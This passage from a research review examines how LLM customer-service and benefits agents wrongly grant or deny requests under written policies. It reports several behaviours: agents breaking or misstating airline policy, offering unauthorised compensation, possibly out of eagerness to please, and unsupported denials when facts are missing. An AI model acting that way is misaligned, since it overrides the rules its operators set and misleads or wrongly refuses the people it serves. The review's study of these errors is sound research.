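The table gives Cao and colleagues' counts for the airline. Each model attempted 50 tasks four times. GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged 131 of the passing runs for at least one violation, such as breaking the policy, misstating it or inventing a price. The researchers read all 131 and confirmed 124. A run can appear in both middle rows.

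| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Passing runs flagged | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Flagged for actions or decisions against the policy | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Flagged for misstating the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Runs that passed with no flag | 44% | 30% | 9% |

These models are now about a year old or more, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The figures also combine errors that promised customers too much with errors that gave them too little. Kimi told one customer they had 48 hours to cancel for free, double what the policy allows. It told another that basic-economy bookings can't be modified, without mentioning that the customer could still change cabin. GPT-5 sometimes offered compensation that the policy did not authorise and sometimes passed customers to a human for no good reason.

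These agents had every clause in the prompt, as did the models that failed on nested exceptions. The Mistral agent stated the grounds for refusing before it made its offer, so it had evidently found the relevant text.

### A workaround the policy does not address

Sometimes the policy doesn't make clear whether an agent has promised too much. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) went through the airline's and the shop's policies clause by clause and found 17 gaps or ambiguities, 15 of them in the airline's.

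Under an airline's policy, customers can't change the flights on a basic-economy ticket, but they can change its cabin "without changing the flights". Suppose a customer pays to upgrade to economy, keeping the same flights, and then asks to change them. Both steps are allowed if the upgraded ticket no longer counts as basic economy, but the policy doesn't specify whether the upgrade has that effect. In von Wright's terms, the workaround is at best weakly permitted.

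Two tasks in the benchmark depend on this point. In the first, a customer wants to switch to a nonstop flight and is willing to upgrade. In the second, the customer with the family emergency asks for a new date after failing to get a refund.

| | Nonstop flight | Family emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer key | Upgrade, then change the flights | Refuse |
| GPT-5, runs passed | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
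| Kimi-K2-Thinking, runs passed | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, runs passed | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Customer's instructions after the 2026 revision | Ask for the upgrade, then the change | Refuse any upgrade |

For the first customer, GPT-5 and Mistral treated the upgrade as the way to change the flights, while Kimi wrote that the basic-economy restriction still applied after the upgrade. For the second customer, GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the workaround in one run and failed that run because of it. Counting those two runs as false grants would be unfair, because the answer key accepted the same steps for the first customer.

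Mistral's three failures with the second customer were different, and they count as false grants under any interpretation. Each time, the model correctly stated a restriction and then violated it, for example by cancelling the booking after concluding that the booking did not qualify.

Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, revised both tasks in 2026 but left the policy unchanged. The original tasks required opposite answers to the same question. Cao describes the revised ones the same way, but they are compatible, because an agent has no workaround to offer a customer who refuses to upgrade. Together, the revised tasks imply that the workaround is allowed when a customer asks for it, but an agent can't learn this from the policy alone. Cao suggests adding a sentence that tells agents not to propose an upgrade for this purpose unless the customer explicitly requests it.

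Gaps like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32 per cent of its runs on those seven and 65 per cent on the rest, while the other two models' pass rates were only about five percentage points lower on the seven. The shop's policy has gaps too, but they did no harm because the shop's software blocks the doubtful actions, whereas the airline's software leaves several rules for the agent to enforce.

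### What a closing clause settles

The airline's compensation rules end with the sentence "Do not offer compensation for any other reason than the ones listed above." That sentence makes the $100 certificate a much clearer error than the upgrade workaround. The agent offered the certificate for a family emergency, which is neither a cancelled nor a delayed flight, so the offer broke the rules even though the policy doesn't mention emergencies.

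The grounds for cancelling a ticket have no such clause. The policy introduces them with "if", not "only if", but it also requires agents to make sure that the cancellation rules apply, which suggests that the list is complete. GPT-5 read the list both ways on the same task. In one run it told the customer that it could not cancel the booking, and in another it said that the listed conditions governed cancellation *for a refund*. If the second reading is right, Mistral's offer to cancel without a refund was permissible and only the certificate was wrong. The answer key is based on the first reading.

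A clause that limits compensation to a list of cases is unclear if the list is unclear. A customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation" can receive a certificate for $50 per passenger once the agent has done so. Under a strict reading, a customer who complains about a delay but wants to keep the flight gets nothing. Under a lenient reading, the certificate compensates for the delay, and the change just usually accompanies it.

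The original answer key used the lenient reading in two tasks, and only one of 24 runs passed, though technical errors cut several short. In one run, GPT-5 decided that a change was necessary, changed the flights and issued a certificate for the right amount. The run failed because the key did not include a flight change.

The closing clause favours the strict reading, because a delay without a change or cancellation is not among the listed reasons. Sierra reached the same conclusion in its revision and removed the certificate from both tasks.

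### Rules that leave out an exception

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) takes the lenient side, treating the original answer key as what the airline wants and the written policy as a faulty description of it. On this view, the airline meant to compensate any eligible customer with a delayed flight, so an agent that follows the text and insists on a change or cancellation makes a false denial. Under Sierra's revised key, the same refusal is correct. The choice of key therefore determines whether a researcher counts refusing the certificate as a false denial or granting it as a false grant.

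The shop offers a more convincing example. Its policy lets customers exchange a delivered item for the same product in a "different product option", such as another colour or size. One customer receives a broken office chair and wants an identical replacement. Taken literally, the policy rules this out, but the answer key allows it. Cao also considered identical exchanges and did not class the clause as ambiguous. But a clear rule can still lack an exception that any sensible shop would make, which would put this customer in Carla's position.

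Choi and colleagues built 30 new tasks around four such gaps and tested two models from 2025. The table shows the share of runs that passed. The last column is for agents using PolicyBank, the paper's method for learning what a policy is supposed to mean.

| | Original tasks | New tasks on gaps | New tasks with PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 66% | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 62% | 30% | 72% |
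| Gemini 3 Pro, shop | 82% | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 87% | 47% | 78% |

PolicyBank keeps notes on when the agent may use each of its tools. After every task, a second model reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then revises the notes, which the agent can look up in later conversations. The developer has to explain what the agent should have done. When Gemini's notes on the airline tasks were based on pass-or-fail feedback alone, the model passed 31 per cent of the new tasks. With clarifications written by people, it passed 90 per cent.

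The method can also overcorrect. Under the written policy, travel insurance pays for cancellations "given health or weather reasons", but the answer key accepted other reasons. After feedback on one such case, the notes became so broad that the agent let an ineligible customer cancel. After more feedback, the agent distinguished unforeseen events from a change of mind. Claude Opus 4.6 overcorrected in a similar way on the spacecraft rules after a change of prompt.

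Learning from feedback also depends on the feedback being right. An agent that had learned how the original key treated delays would now issue certificates that Sierra's revised key forbids.

### Eagerness to please

The agents in these tests had the policy, so missing text doesn't explain their false grants. One possible explanation is that models give way to please the customer, since developers reward answers that people prefer. The Mistral agent presented its certificate as goodwill towards someone in distress. It made the offer right after looking up the booking, before the customer had objected to anything, though the customer had mentioned the emergency at the start. MyCity's answers presumably pleased the landlords, employers and shopkeepers who asked.

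Other results count against eagerness to please as a general explanation. GPT-5 withheld certificates from customers with delayed flights in all four runs of one delay task, where an agent eager to please would have issued them. Gemini 3 Pro failed nearly all the new airline tasks, most of which called for compensation or a cancellation that the written policy did not support. Telling a gold member that they get one free bag instead of three would not please them either. Careless reading would produce errors both for and against the customer, as these agents did, though some models may be more eager to please than others. In the delay tasks, Mistral was the only one of Cao's three models to issue certificates without changing the booking.

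Comparing calm and upset customers who make the same request would help to separate eagerness to please from other causes of wrongly granted requests. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives agents the same airline policy and tests them with emotional customers. If eagerness to please is the cause, agents should wrongly grant more requests when the customer is upset. A lower overall score would not show this, because it could also come from agents refusing more requests.

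A tester could put the same question to a chatbot like MyCity's twice, first as an employer asking whether they can take a share of their workers' tips, then as a waiter asking whether the boss can take a share of theirs. If the chatbot answers "yes" to the employer and "no" to the waiter, it must have had some access to the rule, which suggests that its answers were skewed toward what each user wanted to hear. If it answers "yes" to both, it more likely never found the prohibition or failed to apply it.

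## Training on text that states exclusions

If missing exclusions cause false grants, adding exclusions to the training text should reduce false grants. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea, but rarely with eligibility rules. Most of their experiments teach a model how negation works in general, and a few teach it particular rules. The model needs both kinds of knowledge to answer correctly about Ben.

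### A large dose of negation

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, tested whether enough negative sentences would teach a model to handle negation. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings, about two-thirds of them containing a negation. For example, "Bills are commonly part of birds" is true and "Bills are never part of birds" is false. Replacing "birds" with "human bodies" makes the first sentence false and the second true.

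Before fine-tuning, the chat model Vicuna tended to label every negative sentence false. It correctly labelled only 2.6 per cent of sentences like "Bills are never part of human bodies". Fine-tuning it on 268,505 of the sentences raised its overall accuracy from 57.8 to 95.7 per cent on test sentences about facts not in the training set. Two human checkers agreed with the answer key about 90 per cent of the time.

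García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained new copies on different mixes. The table gives the percentage each copy got right. A verbal negation attaches the negative word to the verb ("is not"), and a non-verbal one attaches it to something else ("in no context").

| Training sentences | Affirmative | Verbal negation | Non-verbal negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Affirmative only | 95.7 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
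| Negative only | 4.5 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Affirmative and verbal negation | 95.4 | 95.5 | 79.5 |
| Affirmative and non-verbal negation | 95.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a score of 6 per cent means the model consistently applied the wrong rule. The copy trained on affirmative sentences judged whether bills belong to birds and ignored "never". The copy trained on negative sentences also ignored the negation, but its answers were right only for the negative versions. If it treated the heating grant the same way, it would reject "Ana can get the grant" and accept "Ben can get the grant", wrongly denying Ana and wrongly approving Ben. Training on exclusions alone would therefore be as harmful as leaving them out.

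Even the mixed training did not transfer reliably. The sentences follow 11 patterns, such as "X is part of Y", and a copy trained on one pattern did not do well on all the others. The small Gemma model that learned to apply exceptions in stories but not in abstract rules had a similar problem. Vicuna is an old model, though, and it had to answer "true" or "false" without reasoning first. It also learned from labelled sentences rather than from thousands of web pages.

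### Learning negation from ordinary text

Labelling sentences is expensive, so later methods use existing text. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained models on pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences, using one of two tasks. In the first, called next sentence polarity prediction, the model uses one sentence to predict whether the next contains a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", so the correct prediction is that the next sentence contains a negation.

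In the other task, the model sees both sentences and has to decide whether the second is the real continuation of the first. Half the time it isn't, because a program has added or removed a negation. For example, "It displayed some images" is not the real continuation if the first sentence describes a blank screen. A manual check found that the program had correctly reversed 96 of 100 altered sentences.

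In 2026, Tan and Blanco used the polarity task to compare how useful three kinds of negative expressions are for training: single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "uncomfortable". The last group usually helped most, even when all three groups had the same number of different expressions and examples. "Ineligible" belongs to that group, so official vocabulary may be more useful for training than it looks, but Tan and Blanco did not test eligibility rules.

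Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, earlier tried to work around negation. Their system finds a negative sentence in the input, has another model restate it without a negation, and adds the restatement to the input. For example, "The island became completely uninhabited" becomes "The island became vacant". One of their two paraphrasing models preserved the meaning in 64 of 100 sampled cases and the other in 83. One paraphrase changed "the unpopular central government" to "the central government". The same error in clause 3 of the heating grant would remove the exclusion.

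All three papers used CondaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain negations. Each passage comes in four versions: the original, a rewording, one that changes what the negation covers, and one without the negation. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. The last two columns give the share of questions it answered correctly for all four versions, which is a stricter test.

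| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | All four right, before | All four right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative restatement (2024) | 64.9% | 67.1% | 29.6% | 31.4% |
| Predicting polarity (2025) | 64.9% | 67.3% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| Spotting a reversed sentence (2025) | 64.9% | 68.0% | 29.6% | 34.0% |
| Predicting polarity, words like "uncomfortable" (2026) | 54.1% | 68.0% | 12.7% | 33.4% |

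The 2026 method appears to have gained far more than the others partly because it started from a lower score for the same model. In their 2024 paper, Rezaei and Blanco had raised the unmodified model's accuracy from an earlier team's 54.1 per cent to 64.9 per cent just by fine-tuning it for longer. Tan and Blanco also ran a control that gave RoBERTa-large extra training on affirmative sentences only, and it reached 63.9 per cent. Most of the 14-point gain therefore probably has little to do with negation. The same control lowered the other three models' scores on CondaQA, so extra training does not always help.

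The gains are also smaller on models closer to today's. The 2024 and 2025 papers tested nothing larger than RoBERTa-large. Tan and Blanco tested models up to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose accuracy on CondaQA rose only from 58.9 to 59.6 per cent, which could be chance. The same model improved from 53.4 to 64.4 per cent on a test of logical inference with negation. On a test of identifying which of two documents answers a query, it improved from 47.8 per cent, slightly below guessing, to 51.3 per cent, slightly above it. Current commercial models are far larger, and these results don't show that the same training would help them.

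### Penalising the wrong answer

Unlikelihood training works like ordinary next-word training but also lowers the probability of words the trainer doesn't want. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. For one unwanted word, the penalty at each step is

−log p(correct word) − α × log(1 − p(unwanted word)),

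where p is the probability the model assigns and α sets how much the second part counts. Suppose Ben asks whether he can get the grant, and the unwanted word is "yes". With α at 1 and natural logarithms, the second part is 2.30 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1. Training reduces the penalty, so it pushes a confident false grant down hardest.

This method is useful when there are more than two possible replies. A trainer who has only the town's incomplete leaflet can penalise "yes" without having to choose between "no" and "the leaflet does not settle it". If "yes" and "no" were the only possible replies, the method would add nothing new, because 1 − p(yes) would equal p(no), so lowering p(yes) would be the same as raising p(no).

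*Don't Say That!* applied the idea to dialogue in the same year, using labelled contradictions. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) then applied it to negation in *Understanding by Understanding Not*. Their program negates a sentence from Wikipedia, such as "Humans have a rational soul". The model sees the original followed by "Humans do not have a rational …", and training lowers the probability of "soul". The model needs the original because a negative sentence may well be true. Without context, "improvements" could be a correct ending for "He did not advocate navigational …".

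They also trained the model to keep its old predictions when the second sentence was an unchanged copy of the first. On factual sentences with an added negation, BERT's average error rate fell from 9 to 4 per cent, while its performance on the versions without the negation stayed about the same. But the test counts any word as correct except the one that completes the original sentence. After training, BERT completed "iOS is not developed by" with "Microsoft" instead of "Apple", but a random word would have passed too. They also used BERT-base, which is tiny by current standards.

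Larger models can also learn from wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect ones. They then chose the answer whose probability under the first copy was highest relative to its probability under the second. The original model scored 60 per cent, the copy trained on correct answers scored 66, and the two copies together scored 81. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points.

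Near misses, or plausible wrong answers, helped most. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" was a more useful wrong answer than "is playing the piano". Training on correct answers alone had barely lowered the probability of such near misses. Ben is a near miss for the heating grant, so a published refusal of someone like him should teach a model more than the refusal of someone who lives in another country. Hamdan and Yuret think the wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has. If so, training on them would not help with an exclusion the model has never read. Some of the gain may also come from learning what the wrong options in a particular test tend to look like. The method only chooses between given answers and can't easily write its own.

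### Learning from recipients and everyone else

Refusals are hard to find, but a town may have records of some people who get a grant and of many others whose eligibility nobody has checked. Positive-unlabelled learning uses these two groups to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into yes and no. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that later work builds on.

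Let π be the share of all residents who qualify. The classifier's total error rate is its false denials plus its false grants, and it's possible to estimate both without a single known refusal:

- False denials, as a share of all residents, are π × the share of known recipients that it rejects.
- False grants are the share of all residents that it accepts, minus π × the share of known recipients that it accepts.

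Suppose 30 per cent of residents qualify, and the classifier accepts 90 per cent of known recipients and 40 per cent of all residents. Correct acceptances are then 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent of residents, false grants are 40 − 27 = 13 per cent, and false denials are 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 per cent.

A flexible program can get a misleadingly good score on this measure by memorising the known recipients. If it accepts all of them but only 10 per cent of residents overall, the estimate of false grants is 10 − 30 = −20 per cent, which is impossible. Kiryo and colleagues replace any negative estimate with zero, so pushing it lower no longer improves the score. In a test on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones, the uncorrected method became worse on new digits as training continued, and the corrected one did not.

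The method depends on knowing π. If the town wrongly believes that 40 per cent of residents qualify, the estimate of false grants in the example drops from 13 to 4 per cent. An error of that size would hide an exclusion that affects a few people in a thousand. The known recipients must also be a random sample of everyone who qualifies, which they are not if a charity publishes only the neediest cases. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the method for groups of very unequal size, where some of the unlabelled positives look much like negatives. Carla would be hard to classify because she differs from Ben only in paying the supplement. Applying the method to a language model would also require text that describes how people pay for heating, whether or not they get the grant.

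### Training on written policies

Companies have begun to train models directly on their rules, mainly because long policies make prompts slow and costly. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu did this with about a hundred policies for detecting risky accounts. Each policy has triggers and exemptions, much like exclusions and exceptions. A language model expanded the policies into case analyses, counterexamples, explanations for different readers and worked decisions, including cases on the boundary between a trigger and an exemption. The finished training text had about 70 million tokens (words and word fragments).

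Wu and colleagues compared two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Both learned from the same 40,989 labelled accounts and had the policy in their prompts, but only one had first trained on the new text. They set each copy's threshold so that at least 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged really were risky. The copy with the extra training caught 71.3 per cent of risky accounts, compared with 56.2 per cent for the other. A third copy, trained on text about fraud without the policies, caught 55.7 per cent, so the content of the policies mattered and not just the subject.

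Overall accuracy was 83.5 per cent with the extra training and 84.0 per cent without it. The training made the model's most confident judgements about risky accounts more reliable. When 90 per cent of the accounts the model cleared had to be innocent, the training raised the share of innocent accounts it recognised from 46.8 to 54.5 per cent. When the requirement was 95 per cent, the training lowered that share from 27.3 to 20.1 per cent. The comparison added triggers and exemptions together, so it can't isolate the effect of the exemptions.

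Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, tried to train models to follow a policy without having it in the prompt. Their method sorts a policy into facts, expected behaviour and conditions, and generates different training text for each. For complicated conditions, it generates many practice scenarios. On invented policies with conditions nested three deep, Qwen2.5-32B completed 52 per cent of tasks after training on 30,000 worked examples, and 85 per cent when it had also trained on the policy text. The stronger Qwen3-32B completed 36 and 47 per cent respectively, compared with 53 per cent when it had the policy in its prompt.

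Rules learned this way were hard to change. The fully trained Qwen3 model completed 25 per cent of tasks when a prompt overrode part of the policy and 5 per cent when a prompt replaced all of it. The untrained model, given the rules in its prompt, completed 53 per cent in both cases. A model trained on SNAP's current savings rules might likewise keep applying them after the law changes, even with the new rules in its prompt.

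### More exclusions, more refusals

Adding exclusions to training text can also teach a model to refuse too often. A model that learns the exclusion without the exception will refuse Carla, whom the town's second leaflet also excluded. The training may also make a model more likely to refuse anyone who asks about a grant. Unlikelihood training carries this risk because Ana's question and Ben's differ by one fact, so lowering the probability of "yes" for Ben can lower it for Ana too.

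When few people are excluded, even a small rise in wrongful refusals can outweigh the benefit of fewer false grants. Suppose 1,000 residents meet the two conditions, and 50 of them have heating included in the rent, including 10 who still qualify because they pay the supplement. A model that approves everybody makes 40 false grants. Suppose new training removes all 40 but makes the model refuse the 10 who pay the supplement and 5 per cent of the other 950. The model then makes about 58 false denials, which is more errors than before. The training reduces total errors only if the model refuses fewer than about 3 per cent of the other 950.

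Training text can guard against this by following each exclusion with its exception and by including people who narrowly qualify. Rezaei and Blanco found in their 2025 experiments that adding negations to some sentences and removing them from others worked better than doing either alone. The equivalent for eligibility would be to include Ben's refusal together with Ana's and Carla's awards, so that the model can't do well by learning to say no in general.

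### An experiment with invented benefits

None of these experiments varied how often the text states an exclusion while keeping the amount of text constant, and then counted false grants and false denials. They are only a selection, so someone may have published such a study. The closest is *The Future of Facts* (2026), which trains models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Its training sentences are all positive, and one of its tests checks whether the model rejects a wrong cure. Ben is a harder case than a wrong cure because he matches the training text's description of someone who qualifies.

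An experiment on eligibility could use 200 invented benefits, so that no model has read about them before. Each would have two conditions. Half would also have an exclusion and an exception, and the other half would have neither. Researchers would write 100 documents about each benefit, all of the same length, and train separate copies of one model on different versions:

1. In one version, no document states the exclusion. In the others, 1, 10, 50 or all 100 of the documents do.
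2. Wherever a document leaves the exclusion out, an equally long sentence about something harmless, such as opening hours, takes its place.
3. Each version comes in two forms, one that states the exception along with the exclusion and one that doesn't.

Separate copies of the model are necessary because a model trained on exclusions in one scheme may start to predict them in others. At 300 words a document, each copy would train on 6 million words, which is little compared with the text in *SIRF*.

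A model may not learn an exclusion from a single mention. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8 per cent with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. An invented benefit may be easier to teach because it contradicts nothing the model already knows, but a pilot should check that the model learns the conditions before anyone tests the exclusions.

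The number of mentions and their share of the text could also have separate effects. Ten mentions in 100 documents may work better than ten in 500, if the other 490 make the model more confident that everyone on a low income qualifies. A further version could test this by adding unrelated text to make up the difference in length. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) similarly argues that researchers studying document training generally should measure exposure, the type of training data and the amount of text separately.

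After training, each copy would answer questions about people like Ana, Ben, Carla and Dora, with "I can't tell" as an acceptable reply. Half the questions would be "Can I get it?" and half "Am I ruled out?", so that a tendency to answer yes or no would not be mistaken for knowledge. Each copy would then answer them again with the full rule in the prompt. With 100 benefits that have an exclusion, a fall in false grants from 80 to 60 per cent would be about three times the standard error, too large to attribute to the chance selection of questions. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how much the results vary between runs.

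| As more documents state the exclusion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| False grants fall and false denials stay level | Missing exclusions were causing the false grants |
| False grants fall and false denials rise, even for people like Ana | The model has become more inclined to refuse |
| False grants fall, but people like Carla get refusals unless the text states the exception | The model has learned the exclusion without its exception |
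| False grants stay high, but disappear with the rule in the prompt | The model fails to store or recall the exclusion |
| False grants stay high even with the rule in the prompt | The model can't apply the exclusion |

In the version with no stated exclusions, a model that gives definite answers will almost certainly make false grants, because it can't infer an arbitrary exclusion. The documents for the 100 benefits without exclusions look just like those for the benefits whose exclusions are missing. Answering yes for people like Ben will therefore be wrong for the half of the benefits that exclude them, and answering no will be wrong for the other half. Only "I can't tell" avoids both errors. In the version where every document states the exclusion, a page without one is good evidence that none exists, so the best model would answer yes with confidence.

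## Testing whether a model knows who is excluded

Any such experiment needs to include ineligible applicants and score them separately from eligible ones, because overall accuracy can hide wrongful approvals. If 90 of 100 test applicants qualify for a benefit, a model that answers yes for everyone scores 90 per cent, even though it wrongly accepts all ten people who don't qualify.

### Cases that differ in one fact

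The basic minimal pair for the invented grant is Ana and Ben, who differ only in whether their rent includes heating. If a model answers yes to both, it can only have missed the exclusion. Carla's case, in which she pays the winter supplement, tests whether the model applies the exception.

A model could still answer correctly about Ana and Ben just by associating "heating included" with "no". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, guarded against such shortcuts in a test about household and industrial tools. A humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room and a bad one in a dangerously wet room, while a dehumidifier reverses both answers, so neither the room nor the tool alone is enough to determine the answer. For the heating grant, a tester could invent another payment, open only to low-income tenants whose rent includes heating. Ana would then qualify only for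 the grant, and Ben only for the payment.

Some applicants should leave out a fact, so that asking a question or declining to answer can be correct. These three all rent flats in the town:

| Applicant | Fact left out | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Farid, income €15,000 | How he pays for heating | Ask, or explain that the answer depends on it |
| Gita, income €25,000 | How she pays for heating | No |
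| Hugo, income €15,000, pays the winter supplement | Whether his rent includes heating | Yes |

Gita earns too much to qualify, regardless of her heating arrangement. If the exclusion applied to Hugo, his supplement would cancel it. A model that asks for more information whenever something is missing would handle Farid's case correctly but get Gita's and Hugo's wrong.

A program should work out the correct answers from the eligibility rule, because models are unreliable at writing pairs of questions in which a small change alters the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether six models could make a small change to a medical question so that a different, specified answer became correct. Only 228 of their 900 attempts were valid. In more than half of the failures, the change was plausible but was not enough to make the specified answer correct.

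Published answer keys contain mistakes too. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests of decisions under written policies. One question asks who can accompany a worker to a grievance meeting "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", but the key lists both. In another test, two identical cases had different answers, "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. A test writer could easily make that mistake with applicants like Farid. A third test's scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. Fixing the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

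### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, long used in psychology, separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they answer yes. It starts with the hit rate H, here the share of eligible applicants who get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of ineligible applicants who get one. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

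The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253.

The formulas assume that each applicant gives the model some amount of evidence that they are eligible, and that the model answers yes when this amount passes a threshold. They also assume that the amounts form two equally wide bell curves, one for eligible applicants and one for ineligible applicants. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, so a negative value means that the model answers yes more readily than a neutral judge would.

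Suppose a model answers yes to 95 per cent of eligible applicants and 40 per cent of ineligible ones. Its d′ is 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.90, and its c is −½ × (1.645 − 0.253), or about −0.70. The table compares this model with one that has the opposite bias.

| | Leans towards yes | Leans towards no | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to eligible applicants | 95% | 60% | 100% |
| Yes to ineligible applicants | 40% | 5% | 100% |
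| d′ | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 |
| c | −0.70 | +0.70 | Strongly negative |
| Accuracy if 90 of 100 qualify | 91.5% | 63.5% | 90% |
| Accuracy if 50 of 100 qualify | 77.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

A test with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible applicants exposes a model that always answers yes, but a model that leans towards yes can still get the same accuracy as one that leans towards no. Dong and colleagues found a similar result in a test of when to use a software tool. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65 and 64 per cent, although gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time.

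Rates of 0 or 100 per cent need a correction because z is infinite there. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers in each group and 1 to the number of applicants. With 50 applicants in each group, a model that always answers yes then gets a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33. But with 90 eligible and 10 ineligible applicants, the same model gets a d′ of 0.85, even though its answers don't distinguish the two groups. Using groups of equal size avoids this problem.

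A model's lean towards one answer also depends on its instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how 13 models refused safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. Their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed less, and less consistently. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise concludes that the criterion, the threshold for choosing one answer over another, depends on both the model and its prompt. A benefits office should therefore test its chatbot with the system prompt it actually uses.

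The equal-width assumption may also be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions, and the assumption failed for all of them, so anyone who publishes d′ and c should also publish the two underlying rates. And c can reflect a preference for the word "no" instead of reluctance to grant. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, asking for example whether using a tool would be a mistake, and found that the apparent caution of 4 of 16 models came almost entirely from this preference, while the other 12 were still cautious.

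Scoring whole pairs is a simpler alternative. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives a model credit only if it answers every case in a group of similar cases correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on pairs like Ana and Ben. But the pair score adds little information beyond the two separate rates. On published pairs of texts, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the pair score was almost exactly the product of the accuracies on each half. For the model that tends to answer yes, that product is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent, and those accuracies alone limit the pair score to between 55 and 60 per cent.

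Publishing how the pairs went wrong is more informative. If that model's errors are independent, it answers yes to both people in 38 per cent of pairs, answers no to both in 3 per cent, and gives each person the wrong answer in 2 per cent. Most of its failures therefore involve wrongly answering yes to people like Ben.

### When a fact is missing

The closest existing test to Farid's case concerns unemployment insurance in Colorado. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions with the help of the state's staff training materials. They left out one to four facts needed for the decision in 56 per cent of the questions. Every system received the relevant law and official guidance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models, first with a standard prompt and then with detailed instructions.

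| | Complete, standard prompt | Facts missing, standard prompt | Complete, detailed instructions | Facts missing, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |

The standard prompt called for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the models could defer, which probably explains part of the poor result. Under the detailed instructions, the models were to answer "Inconclusive" if critical information was missing. GPT-5.2 then deferred in most of the cases where it should have, but it also became worse at deciding cases with complete information.

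Afane and colleagues scored 89 per cent on both kinds of case by splitting the work into steps. One copy of Sonnet 4.5 lists what the law requires, another checks each requirement against the facts, and a third reviews the result. The system decides only if no critical fact is missing.

The direction of the errors is unexpected under the omission hypothesis. Afane and colleagues analysed 139 cases with missing facts. With the standard prompt, Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of them, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The balance between unsupported denials and unsupported approvals varied by model.

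These models are about a year old, and newer ones can do much better, at least on other subjects. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models about land changes in four decades of satellite images, and accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer to any question. The table shows how often five models gave that answer.

| | Evidence really was insufficient | Recognition questions | Questions answerable by calculation |
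|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

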